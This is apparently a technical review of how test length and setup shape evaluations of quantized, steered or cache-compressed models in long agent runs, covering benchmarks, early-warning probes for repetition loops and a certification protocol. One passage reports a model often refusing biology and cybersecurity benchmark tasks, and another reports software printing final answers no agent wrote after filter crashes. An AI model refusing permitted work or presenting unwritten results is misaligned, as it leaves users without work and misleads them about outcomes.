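The length of a test can reverse its verdict. In one test of tool use, an unmodified model succeeded every time when the task took 4 steps, but only about one time in eight when it took 16. Longer tasks also involve more work, and often harder work, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model breaks down late. There is less evidence for modified models, because few studies change only the length and also run the unmodified model at every length.

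### More steps of the same task

The tool-use result comes from *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026). Each agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, calling a tool at every node to find the next one, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. Nine models, mostly from 2024, attempted chains of four lengths. The table shows the success rates for six of the models.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
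|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Seven of the nine models never failed at two steps, so a two-step test couldn't have ranked them. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B were still tied at four steps, but at eight steps they scored 20% and 87%.

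All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 15, which suggests 15 attempts at each length. With so few attempts, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 80%, and a score of 13% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 38%. Qwen2.5-72B's fall is far too large to be chance, but Qwen2.5-7B's apparent improvement between 4 and 16 steps could easily be due to chance.

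Ordinary compounding doesn't explain Qwen2.5-72B's fall either. A 16-step chain is as long as two 8-step chains, so if the failure rate per step were constant, 87% success at 8 steps would mean about 75% at 16. The model's failure rate per step must have risen. But Mittal found that a constant success rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high and then dropped sharply.

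Mittal also argues that the hazard generally rises within a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But that average includes steps taken after the first error, and the agents rarely recovered from errors, so the average would fall even if the hazard were constant.

Newer models also show steep declines. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot that moves coloured cubes. As the robot tasks got longer over four levels, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. The researchers ran each level three times, and the percentages are consistent with 27 attempts per level.

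In each of these robot tasks, the model wrote one short plan, the simulator carried it out, and a person judged the result. The decline therefore shows that planning several movements together is hard, but it is not evidence of what happens thousands of tokens into a run. If the second level combined two tasks as hard as those in the first, GPT-5-mini should have completed about 86% of them, but it completed 41%. Combined tasks can be harder than their parts. For example, moving one object may disturb another.

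In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from difficulty. They had GLM-4.5 explore a grid of symbols with hidden effects and work out what each symbol did. The model earned 34.4% of the available points with one symbol and 5.6% with five. They concluded that length could be the main obstacle.

The scoring makes this decline look worse than it was. Multiplying each percentage by the number of symbols gives the equivalent of 0.34 correct answers with one symbol and 0.28 with two, three, four or five, so the percentage fell mostly because there was more to find. The agent may also have explored too little in the longer tasks, since it made about 46 tool calls with one symbol and only 88 with five, or about 18 per symbol.

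Luo and colleagues also kept the task fixed and varied the number of steps the agent could take from 25 to 150, with 32 runs at each setting. The grid score peaked at 7.3 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. The drop is small, and lost message history may have contributed to it. The standard setup discarded the oldest messages once there were more than 200, and the longest grid runs averaged 252 tool calls.

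### A shorter test that was no easier

Shortening a task doesn't always make it easier. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Of 16 models with three runs each, only three finished any run with more than $1 million. Their best results were $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximize cash by the end, every model they evaluated finished with less than it started with.

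This suggests that the agents struggled with business decisions even over a short period. But the score also depends on the test's length, because the company has to pay for advertising and development before much revenue arrives. A shorter test leaves less time to earn the money back.

A shorter test could also have overrated a model. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in a run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, so a 50-day test would have missed both bankruptcies.

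Even the full 500 days didn't test one continuous long context, because the software cleared the agent's history every simulated week and kept only the system prompt and a memory file that the agent could edit. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes between the number of steps a task needs, the number of tokens a model can attend to, and whether information persists between sessions. These can vary independently. A compressed cache that failed only after two simulated weeks' worth of tokens could therefore pass all 500 days of this test.

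### What short stages predict

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate ordinary compounding from any further loss on long tasks. A tester divides the task into stages with clear pass conditions and starts the agent at each stage with the earlier work already complete. If qᵢ is its chance of passing stage i, then the predicted chance of completing all n stages is

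P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The tester then runs the whole task without resets and measures the actual success rate, P_observed. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

Suppose an agent passes each of 20 stages 98% of the time. The predicted success rate for the whole task is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If the agent actually succeeds 40% of the time, the residual is ln(0.67/0.40), or 0.51. Compounding alone accounts for the drop from 98% to 67%, and the residual measures the further drop to 40%. A residual of zero means that the actual rate matched the prediction, and a negative one means that the agent did better than predicted.

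The estimate needs a lot of data. With independent trials, its variance is approximately

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢ·qᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀·P_observed)

where mᵢ is the number of trials of stage i and m₀ is the number of full runs. In the example, 100 trials of every stage and 100 full runs would give a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.78. With only 20 full runs, the interval would include zero, so the tester couldn't rule out that compounding explained everything.

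Even a precise residual doesn't identify a cause. The agent might have lost track of the goal, been distracted by a long history, or built on faulty earlier work. The stage where success first falls below the prediction may also come long after the original mistake.

The result also depends on how the tester sets up the short stages. An agent started at stage 12 can learn from the setup what that stage is, which it would have to work out for itself in a full run. It may also get more total time when the stages are run separately. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that two reasonable setups could produce residuals with opposite signs, and recommend drawing a firm conclusion only when the sign is the same across setups.

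Peng and colleagues cite an experiment, ChainSWE, that shows why the starting state matters. Coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 later failures in the main setting, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. This is good evidence that inherited faults caused much of the loss, although the experiment didn't include a prediction for the whole chain based on the separate success rates. Peng and colleagues found no study that had carried out their full procedure.

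### The comparison an intervention needs

For a modified model, the most useful quantity is the change in its score with length minus the change in the baseline's score:

D = (M_long − M_short) − (B_long − B_short)

Here M is the modified model's score and B is the baseline's. If a quantized model falls from 90% on the shorter test to 60% on the longer one, while the baseline falls from 92% to 70%, D is −30 − (−22), or −8 percentage points. The longer test therefore shows eight points more harm from quantization than the shorter one.

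A negative D doesn't establish that damage builds up, because the gap can also widen when the intervention has the same effect at every token, as in the earlier example of a doubled hazard.

The conclusion can also depend on whether the loss of accuracy is measured in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. In the tests by Lotfi and colleagues described earlier, 3-bit AWQ lowered their smallest model's accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% on MATH-500 and from 17.5% to 4.5% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the full-precision model's outputs were nearly four times as long. The loss in percentage points was three times as large on MATH-500. But the relative loss was larger on LiveCodeBench, where the quantized model kept only 26% of the original accuracy, compared with 55% on MATH-500. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, because the benchmarks also differ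 in subject and difficulty.

Mittal's other experiments come closer to the right comparison because they test a change to how the model runs, trimming an agent's history, at several task lengths. On three simpler kinds of task, agents carried out the same operations with either the full history or a shortened one plus a record of the current state. Between 2 and 32 steps, each doubling of the length reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and 50% with the shortened one. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.000003).

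Trimming an agent's context removes useful information as well as length, so Mittal goes too far in concluding that agents fail because of the number of steps and not the length of the context. Luo and colleagues had more success when they cleared the history near the context limit and told the agent to reread its own notes, so which information an agent keeps may matter more than the amount.

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) reduced Qwen3-0.6B's weights to an average of about 2.8 bits, trained the quantized model to imitate the original, and recorded what share of each model's outputs was still running after each number of tokens. On 200 MATH-500 problems, the two models looked similar for the first few dozen tokens and then separated. A test that ended after a few dozen tokens would have found almost no difference, but by the token limit, 95% of the quantized model's outputs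 were unfinished, compared with 27% of the original's, and 70% ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12%.

The table shows which studies make this kind of comparison. A study varies length alone if it keeps the task and settings the same.

| Intervention and study | Lengths compared | Baseline at each length? | Length varied alone? | Change beyond the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Xenos and colleagues) | First three and last three of 20 turns | Yes | Yes, within conversations | Fluency fell 52 points more with CAA and 15 more with CCS |
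| Steering (Wei and colleagues) | 32 to 8,464 steps | Yes | No, the planned storm also lasted longer | Unknown for static steering, judged at one length |
| Quantized weights (*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*) | All lengths up to the token limit | Yes | Yes, within outputs | Gap in unfinished outputs grew from near zero to 68 points |
| Quantized weights (Alimaskina and colleagues) | Limits of about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens | Yes | Yes | Gap widened because only the original improved much |
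| Quantized weights (Lotfi and colleagues) | Benchmarks with different output lengths | Yes | No, difficulty also changed | Direction depends on the scale |
| Quantized recurrent state (Yao and colleagues) | First and last 256 of 6,144 tokens | Yes | Yes, on a fixed text | Loss rose by 2.00 more for Qwen and 0.12 more for Kimi |
| Cache compression (Hwang and colleagues) | Limits of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens | Yes | Yes, if the compression settings stayed the same | Accuracy gap grew 8.7 points for SnapKV and shrank 1.9 for the best method |
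| Cache compression (Zhu and colleagues) | Benchmarks with different output lengths | Yes | No, difficulty also changed | Can't be separated from difficulty |
| Pruning (Lee and colleagues) | 200 tokens in the main comparison | Yes | No | None measured |
| Fine-tuning (Merrill and Srivastava) | First and last tenths of meetings | Yes, with prompts | Yes, with a short context | Recognizability changed by 0.048 less on average |

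Only six of these ten studies vary length alone, and none of those six evaluates an agent that uses tools. The highest limit stated for any of the six is about 32,000 tokens, slightly below the median of 36,000 for the ordinary coding runs described earlier. The pruning study doesn't compare lengths. Su and colleagues point out that engineers designed most cache methods for long inputs and short outputs. This may partly explain the shortage of length comparisons, since researchers testing those methods have little reason to vary output length.

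The Conrad experiment shows how hard it is to change only the length. In its longest runs, each level of the storm lasted for 16 steps instead of one, so the model had to describe a hurricane for much longer. A higher rate of bad passages could come from the length of the run or from the extra time at the height of the storm.

### Which runs to count

A tester who chooses suitable lengths can still get a misleading result by leaving out runs, such as those that reached the token limit. In the test with 200 MATH-500 problems, that would leave 10 outputs from the quantized model and 146 from the original. The 10 would probably be answers to easy problems. If eight were right, the tester would report 80% accuracy for a model that had solved 4% of the 200 problems.

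Marking every unfinished output as wrong avoids this bias, but it can penalize a model that only needs more tokens, as with the quantized models described earlier. Reporting the share of unfinished outputs separately lets readers distinguish them from wrong answers.

Scoring only the runs that reach a late stage causes a different bias. Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and both versions of a model, when they reach stage 10, pass it on 99% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. The baseline reaches stage 10 on every task, so it passes about 80% of the time. The modified model reaches it on all the easy tasks but only 10 of the hard ones, so it passes about 93% of the time. It appears better at stage 10 only because it failed most of the hard tasks earlier. Counting every run that started avoids this mistake.

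Task selection can also create a false difference. For their website and operating-system tests, Wang and colleagues started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run and then lengthened them. Some of those successes may have been lucky, which would make the model look more reliable on short tasks than it was. The same problem arises if a tester gives a modified model only the tasks that the baseline solved. If both versions solve each task 80% of the time, the baseline scores 100% on the selected tasks and the modified model scores about 80%. Running both versions again after the selection removes the false gap.

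Some changes also take effect only in long runs, so a simple comparison can't separate their effect from that of length. In the very long programming tasks of Desai and colleagues, none of the 71 runs with a compacted history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may have caused some failures, but runs that were already going badly may also have lasted long enough to need it. Mittal instead ran the same tasks with full and shortened histories, so failing runs couldn't end up in the shortened group just because they had lasted longer.

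Longer tests can reveal recovery as well as damage. The quantized customer-service agents described earlier often called tools that didn't exist, but usually recovered in time to finish the task. Suppose 10% of an agent's runs go wrong at step 50, and four in five of those recover between steps 60 and 100. The failure rate would be 10% if the test scored the task at step 60, but 2% if it scored the task at step 100. An intervention that prevented every recovery would leave the rate at step 60 unchanged and raise the rate at step 100 from 2% to 10%.

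## Can early signs replace a long test?

No early sign found so far can replace a long test. Some monitors warn that a model is about to start repeating itself, but usually only a few hundred tokens ahead, and the monitor that warns earliest raises many false alarms. Nobody has shown that any of them works on outputs longer than those used to develop it.

Early signs are appealing mostly because testers could generate far fewer tokens. Running 500 outputs to 100,000 tokens each takes 50 million tokens, while stopping each at 500 takes 250,000. If the first 500 tokens revealed which outputs would fail later, a tester could do the same job with 0.5% of the tokens. Early detection is plausible for damage that builds up gradually, because it might show in the model's activations before the text goes wrong.

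Early signs can't replace a long test for damage that hasn't started. Before a cache method such as RPC makes its first deletion, a monitor might flag a task on which deletions would be risky, but there is no damage yet to detect.

### Warning, detection and certification

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks for a monitor. Response classification means judging a finished output, failure detection means noticing a failure that has already started, and early warning means sounding an alarm before a failure starts. Certification differs from all three because it is a claim made before deployment about how often outputs of a given length will fail.

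Their evaluation method, PREWARN, scores each alarm by its distance from the onset of the failure. They applied it to repetition loops in three unmodified chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. An output counted as degenerate if it entered a loop that lasted until the limit, and the onset was the first token of the loop's first cycle.

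A language model marked the onsets, and people then checked every test output that had reached the limit and received a verdict. The check mattered most for Apertus-8B, for which they moved about a quarter of the onsets. In ten cases, the language model had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, which would have made some late alarms look like warnings.

The monitors were mainly linear probes, which compute a score from the model's activations at each token. An alarm goes off the first time the score reaches a threshold τ. To set the threshold, the researchers chose a false-alarm budget β and used a separate set of outputs:

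τ(β) = the lowest τ at which at most a share β of healthy outputs raise any alarm

With a false-alarm limit of 5%, for example, at most one healthy output in 20 may raise an alarm. Fixing the alarm threshold in advance prevents a tester from picking whichever one happens to work best on the test outputs.

Researchers more often score monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A rule based only on length gives a score of 1 to the last token of any output that reaches the 4,096-token limit, and 0 to every other token. This rule had an AUROC of at least 0.9988 on all three models, because every degenerate output reaches the limit by definition and very few healthy ones do. But it can't raise an alarm until token 4,096, when the loop has already used up the rest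 of the output.

De Negri and colleagues also rearranged the scores of real probes without changing their AUROC. About 95% of first alarms came before the onset when they shuffled each output's scores at random, compared with 1% to 2% when they kept only the highest score in each output. A high AUROC therefore does not show whether a monitor gives a warning before the onset.

### How far ahead the alarms come

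The table shows results for probes trained on each model's ordinary activations. The median onsets follow from how late the length rule's alarms were.

| Model | Degenerate outputs | Median onset | First alarm before onset, 5% budget | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm, 5% budget | Median first alarm, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 3.2% | Token 820 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset | 38 after |
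| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | Token 1,138 | 59% | 34% | 137 before | 250 after |
| Mistral-7B | 8.6% | Token 408 | 26% | 17% | 108 after | 300 after |

The probes did find signs of a coming loop on Apertus and Llama. The researchers also trained probes together with small changes to the layers below them, which requires a second pass through those layers. At their best layers, these probes gave a median warning of 232 tokens on Apertus and 182 on Llama, but the median alarm on Mistral still came 44 tokens late. Six simpler monitors, based on length, repeated words or the model's confidence, gave warnings little or no more often than random alarms did.

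A warning of this kind could help an operator stop a run or try a different continuation before the loop starts, although De Negri and colleagues haven't tested this. But it adds almost nothing to a certificate. If a loop will begin at token 60,000, a monitor that gives 232 tokens of warning won't raise an alarm until about token 59,768. The absence of an alarm at the end of a 4,096-token test is therefore evidence about only the next few hundred tokens, not the other 95,000.

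On every model, more than half of the recorded loops had also started by token 1,200, so a moderately short test would have caught them without a monitor. The data couldn't include loops that would have started after token 4,096.

False alarms are another obstacle in long runs. On Apertus, about 3,500 healthy test outputs produced roughly 200 false alarms at the 5% budget, compared with 116 true alarms, of which about 76 came before the onset. Those outputs were mostly short, so random alarms on one token in 10,000 were enough to use up the whole budget. At that rate, a healthy run of 100,000 tokens would have ten false alarms on average, and keeping 95% of such runs free of false alarms would require a rate about 200 times lower. Even a fivefold cut in the budget, from 5% to 1%, made the median alarm late on all three models. An operator could accept more false alarms if each one triggered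 only a quick check.

The probes may also respond partly to output length. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after the point where a healthy output would have ended, so a late position in the training data was itself evidence of a loop. The probes also raised more false alarms as healthy outputs got longer. In a 100,000-token agent run, nearly every position is later than any in the probes' training data.

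Much longer warnings come from Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, who studied eight reasoning models on long arithmetic and logic puzzles. They trained a classifier to tell the activations of looping sentences from those of normal ones, then added up its scores:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here xᵢ is the score of sentence i and r is the average score in outputs without loops. A single odd sentence barely moves the total, but a run of them raises it enough to trigger an alarm. The method flagged 64% to 76% of looping outputs before the word-for-word repetition began, on average about 1,300 to 1,870 tokens earlier.

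Part of that lead depends on what counts as the start of the failure. Duan and colleagues found that the models first went over the same ideas in different words and only later repeated themselves exactly. They counted the exact repetition as the failure, so an alarm during the earlier phase was a warning, but it would be a detection if going over the same ideas already counted as failure. The 3-bit model that kept reinterpreting "eight-digit" for 5,500 tokens had already gone wrong, whether or not it ever repeated a sentence.

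The method also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of outputs without loops. The test sets contained similar numbers of looping and normal outputs, so they understate the share of alarms that would be false in ordinary use. One of the models, with 14 billion parameters, fell into this kind of loop in 6% to 7% of its outputs on two standard benchmarks. At the 6% rate, 1,000 outputs would produce about 46 correct early alarms and 263 false ones.

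### Does the Fatigue Index predict failure?

The Fatigue Index, from Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, detects repetition well but predicts it only weakly. It combines three signals at each token:

FI = 0.40 × (1 − A) + 0.35 × φ(E) + 0.25 × min(D/κ, 1)

A is the share of last-layer attention that goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt. E is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and φ(E) is zero when E is between 3.8 and 5.0 and rises toward 1 outside that range. D is the distance between the current activation and the one at the end of the prompt, and κ is the distance at which the third signal reaches its maximum. The index rises as the model attends less to its instructions, its predictions become unusually certain or uncertain, or its activation moves away from its starting state.

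The study covered nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but most of the validation used one old model, OPT-2.7B, and no output exceeded 120 tokens. The index separated the most repetitive quarter of outputs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.976 on one set of questions (the abstract gives 0.95). Entropy alone reached 0.954. Repetitive text usually has low entropy, so part of this accuracy comes from overlap between the predictor and the outcome. Attention to the prompt scored 0.307, worse than chance, although it has the largest weight in the index.

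Over whole outputs, the index's correlation with the amount of repetition was 0.82 to 0.86, but it fell to about 0.4 when Marwah and colleagues used only the first 20 tokens. They describe online detection of repetition as their main validated claim and say the index isn't designed to give strong early warnings from single steps.

They also report that lower numerical precision makes fatigue begin earlier. They compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a model over about 100 tokens. Attention and distance hardly differed, but entropy fell further and varied more at 4 bits. In the main comparison, the researchers had to reconstruct the 4-bit entropy curve from summary statistics after a plotting error, though two further data sets showed a similar pattern. The result suggests that quantization changes how confident the model is early on, as the comparisons of quantized and full-precision predictions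 did. It doesn't establish that failures start sooner, because the researchers didn't measure when repetition began in either version.

The formula is also a poor fit for long runs. With a prompt of 1,446 tokens, attention to the first part of the prompt was close to zero from the start, which alone adds almost 0.40 to the index. If the distance signal also reaches its maximum, the index is about 0.65 even when entropy is healthy. The proposed alarm turns on at 0.50 and off below 0.40, so in a long agent run it could stay on permanently even if nothing was wrong. Even in the 120-token tests, the average index was above 0.80.

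### Predicting whether steering will work

The earliest predictions, made after six tokens, come from work on steering. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered outputs from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They combined 50 prompts with 150 concepts, such as emojis or a lawyer's persona, and up to 45 steering strengths. A language model labelled each output as under-steered if the concept was missing, successful if the answer was coherent and contained the concept, or over-steered if the output no longer answered the prompt sensibly.

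To predict the label, the researchers ran the first six tokens of each output through the model with and without the steering vector. Because the text was the same, any difference in the activations came from the steering. At several layers, they measured the size of this difference and how closely it aligned with the vector, then trained a set of decision trees on these measurements. For the simpler of the two steering methods, more than 75% of the useful information came from the first two tokens.

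For that method, the predictor had a macro-F1 score of about 0.8 on concepts it had seen in training and about 0.7 on new ones. Macro-F1 gives the three outcomes equal weight, and a perfect score is 1. The predictor caught 87% to 93% of over-steered outputs but often mistook successful steering for under-steering. On familiar concepts, much of its accuracy could come from knowing the strength and size of the vector. For Llama-3.2-3B, a predictor using only those two numbers scored 0.78 on these concepts, compared with 0.80 using the full set of measurements. On new concepts, it scored 0.64 with the two numbers and 0.72 with the full set, so the activations added information that carried over.

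The predictor is useful for choosing a strength. Fan and colleagues used it to rank the possible strengths, then tried up to 20 of them. They found a successful one almost as often as a complete search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. They still had to generate full outputs to confirm that the chosen strengths worked.

Early prediction is much less useful for late failures. Fan and colleagues don't report how long the full outputs were. The prompts were mostly everyday requests, such as how to make chocolate chip cookies, and the longest output any of them specified was an essay of about 1,000 words. Each output also received a single label, with no record of where it went wrong. The predictor could therefore have learned to recognize only steering that is too strong from the first sentence, and not steering that fails later. In the 20-turn conversations described earlier,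 one method produced fluent replies 98% of the time at first and 83% at the end, so a correct prediction about its first reply would almost always have been "success".

Other work on predicting steering has even less to do with output length. *Predictable Steering* used the position of a token's activation along the steering direction to predict whether steering would succeed on individual examples, and tested its choice of steering layer on multiple-choice questions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) leaves systematic tests on multi-token answers to future work.

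### New interventions and greater lengths

An early sign could shorten the testing of a modified model only if it worked for a new modification and for outputs longer than those used to develop the sign.

| Method | How far ahead | Tested on a new intervention? | Tested on a greater length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (De Negri and colleagues) | Median of 137 to 232 tokens on two models, none on the third | No, only on new kinds of prompt | No, 4,096 tokens throughout |
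| Summed sentence scores (Duan and colleagues) | Average of about 1,300 to 1,870 tokens | No | No, calibrated and tested on the same benchmark |
| Fatigue Index (Marwah and colleagues) | No lead time measured | Signals compared at 4 bits, but not their accuracy | No, at most 120 tokens |
| Steering predictor (Fan and colleagues) | From token 6 to the end of the reply | Yes, new concepts and, for one model, a different steering method | No |

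On programming and medical questions that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training, the share of loops preceded by an alarm fell from 59% to 20% for Llama and from 26% to 12% for Mistral. The probes with adapted layers did better. On Apertus, they gave a warning before nearly every loop, but that test included only 24 loops.

An intervention could disturb a probe more directly, because it changes the activations from which the probe computes its score. Suppose a probe gives activation h the score w·h + b, and an engineer adds a steering vector v with strength λ at the same layer. The new score is

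w·(h + λv) + b = (w·h + b) + λ(w·v)

Every score moves by the same amount, λ(w·v), whether or not the output is more likely to fail. A positive shift causes more false alarms on healthy outputs, and a negative shift may make the probe miss loops it used to catch. A tester could recalibrate the threshold on outputs from the steered model, but would need to know which of those outputs were healthy.

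The same problem applies to length, where it is expensive to solve. A sign at token 500 might identify 80% of the outputs that will fail by token 100,000. Estimating that 80% to within about 11 percentage points takes around 50 failed runs. If one run in ten fails, the tester needs about 500 runs of up to 100,000 tokens each, or up to 50 million tokens in total. With those runs, the tester could already measure the model's failure rate directly, to within about three points. The early sign would save money only on the next modified model, and only if it worked there too.

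## What would it take to certify a modified model for long agent runs?

To certify a modified model for long agent runs, a tester would need to run both it and the unmodified baseline several hundred times each, at the full length expected in deployment and in the agent software the model will use. For runs of 36,000 tokens, the output would cost at most a few thousand dollars at one current list price, but for runs of a million tokens it could cost tens of thousands. Cheaper tests can be enough to reject a bad model, but certifying a good one with them requires an assumption about the part of the run they leave out.

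### How many clean tokens are enough?

If the hazard is h at every token, the chance of writing n tokens without a failure is about e^−hn. The highest hazard that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is therefore

h = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n tokens without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the hazard is no higher than 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A thousand clean outputs of 256 tokens add up to 256,000 tokens, which limits the hazard to about 0.000012 per token. At that hazard, 66% of 36,000-token runs would survive, but only about one million-token run in 120,000 would. The model may be far more reliable than that, but the test can't show it. Guaranteeing 99% survival over a million tokens requires a hazard of at most one in 100 million per token, which would take about 300 million clean tokens to establish.

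Even 300 million tokens without a failure may not be enough if they come from short outputs. The table shows the minimum probability of surviving a million tokens that they would establish with 95% confidence, under different assumptions about the hazard.

| Length of each test | Number of tests | Constant hazard | Hazard proportional to position | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1.17 million | 99% | Almost 0% | Nothing |
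| 10,000 tokens | 30,000 | 99% | 37% | Nothing |
| 100,000 tokens | 3,000 | 99% | 90% | Nothing |
| 500,000 tokens | 600 | 99% | 98% | Nothing |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 300 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The last row needs no assumption because each full-length run directly tests whether the model survives a run of that length. If 99% of runs survived, 300 clean runs in a row would happen about 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs show with about 95% confidence that the survival rate is at least 99%. At the same confidence, it takes about 60 clean runs to show 95% survival and 30 to show 90%. These counts are the same whether a run has a thousand tokens or a million.

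Requiring zero failures also rejects many good models. A model that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the tolerated rate, would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. Allowing up to two failures would raise its chance of passing from 22% to 39%, but the tester would need about 630 runs for the same guarantee.

Rejecting a bad model takes far fewer tokens than certifying a good one. A hundred tests of 4,096 tokens would usually miss two of the three invented models from the first section. Five runs of 100,000 tokens, which use slightly more tokens in total, would catch each of the three models 99% of the time. A tester limited to half a million tokens should therefore use at least some of them for full-length runs.

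### A setting that worked in chat

A test of the right length can still mislead if it runs the model in the wrong setting. Engineers usually choose a steering strength in single-turn chat, but an agent's prompt also contains format rules, tool descriptions and the results of earlier actions. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, varied steering strength on six models in chat and in a simple agent program with dummy tools, and compared the strength needed for half the full effect in each setting.

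One model needed stronger steering as an agent, three needed weaker steering, and the other two showed no clear shift. The upward shift is less certain because it appeared in only one model and was no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule for which strengths to include.

Testing steering at a single strength can't reveal such a shift. In an invented example, weak steering produces the intended behaviour in 10% of chat answers and 40% of agent answers, while strong steering produces it in 95% and 85%. The agent looks four times as responsive as the chat model at the weak setting, but slightly less responsive at the strong one. In all five cases that Pinto could score this way, steering appeared to have a larger effect in the agent than in chat at one strength and a smaller effect at another.

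A tester can't rely on a correction factor either, because Pinto tried to predict the shift for a new model and got the direction wrong. For now, the tester has to try a range of strengths in the agent's own software.

If the damage from steering shifts along with its effect, a strength that is safe in chat could cause a late failure in an agent, as in the earlier invented example where slightly stronger steering made a stable output break down late. The study can't show whether this happens through the KV cache, because its software recomputed the whole cache at every turn, so altered entries could not carry over between turns.

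Other parts of the setup can change a result just as much. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tested that model with two other Claude models as fallbacks, because Fable 5.1 often refused biology and cybersecurity tasks. The score on SRE Bench was 22.9% with the fallbacks, but 10.7% when any task that used one counted as a failure, so more than half of the successes had involved another model. A certificate therefore has to name everything that was running, including the fallbacks.

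### A protocol

A full test could follow these steps:

1. Write down the whole configuration, including the precision, steering settings, cache size, sampling temperature, tools, fallback models and rules for shortening the history.
2. Choose the deployment horizon from logs of real runs, in the unit that suits the intervention, and define what counts as a failure.
3. Decide how large a loss is acceptable relative to the unmodified baseline, before running anything.
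4. Run both versions on the same tasks, in the same agent software, more than once per task and up to the deployment horizon.
5. Record where each failure began. For every other run, record where it ended and why.
6. Compare the survival curves of the two versions, and their hazards at different positions.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the configuration that could affect long runs.

The tolerated loss has to be relative because unmodified models fail too. Suppose the baseline's survival is p and the tolerated loss is d. For 95% confidence that the loss is smaller than d, and an 80% chance that a model with no loss at all will pass, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

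n ≈ 6.2 × 2p(1 − p)/d²

With p = 0.8, the test takes about 200 runs of each version if the tolerated loss is 10 percentage points, and about 790 if it is 5 points.

Most runs will end without a failure, and the survival curve has to account for them. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies together the share of runs that got past each failure:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/r₁) × (1 − d₂/r₂) × …

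Here dᵢ is the number of runs that failed at the i-th failure point up to t, and rᵢ is the number still going just before it. Suppose 4 of 100 runs fail early, 46 finish their tasks, and 5 of the remaining 50 then fail. The estimated survival is 0.96 × 0.90, or about 86%, although 91 of the 100 runs never fail.

Both figures are useful. The 91% is the share of these tasks that users would see completed without a failure. The 86% estimates what that share would be if every run were long, but it assumes that the 46 finished runs would have been as likely to fail later as the runs that continued. This assumption is doubtful because easy tasks usually finish sooner.

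Recording why a run ended is important. In their November 2026 study, described earlier, Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the run. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Such runs need their own category. Counting them as failures of the model would be wrong, and so would leaving them out, because users would still receive the made-up answer.

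To measure how the hazard changes with position, the tester divides the run into bands and, for each band, divides the number of failures by the number of tokens written. If the ratio of the modified model's hazard to the baseline's rose from band to band, that would show that damage builds up, but estimating the ratio precisely takes many failures. If a band has 10 failures, the true average could be from about 5 to 18, so a model could pass the overall test while the tester still knew little about how its hazard changes during a run.

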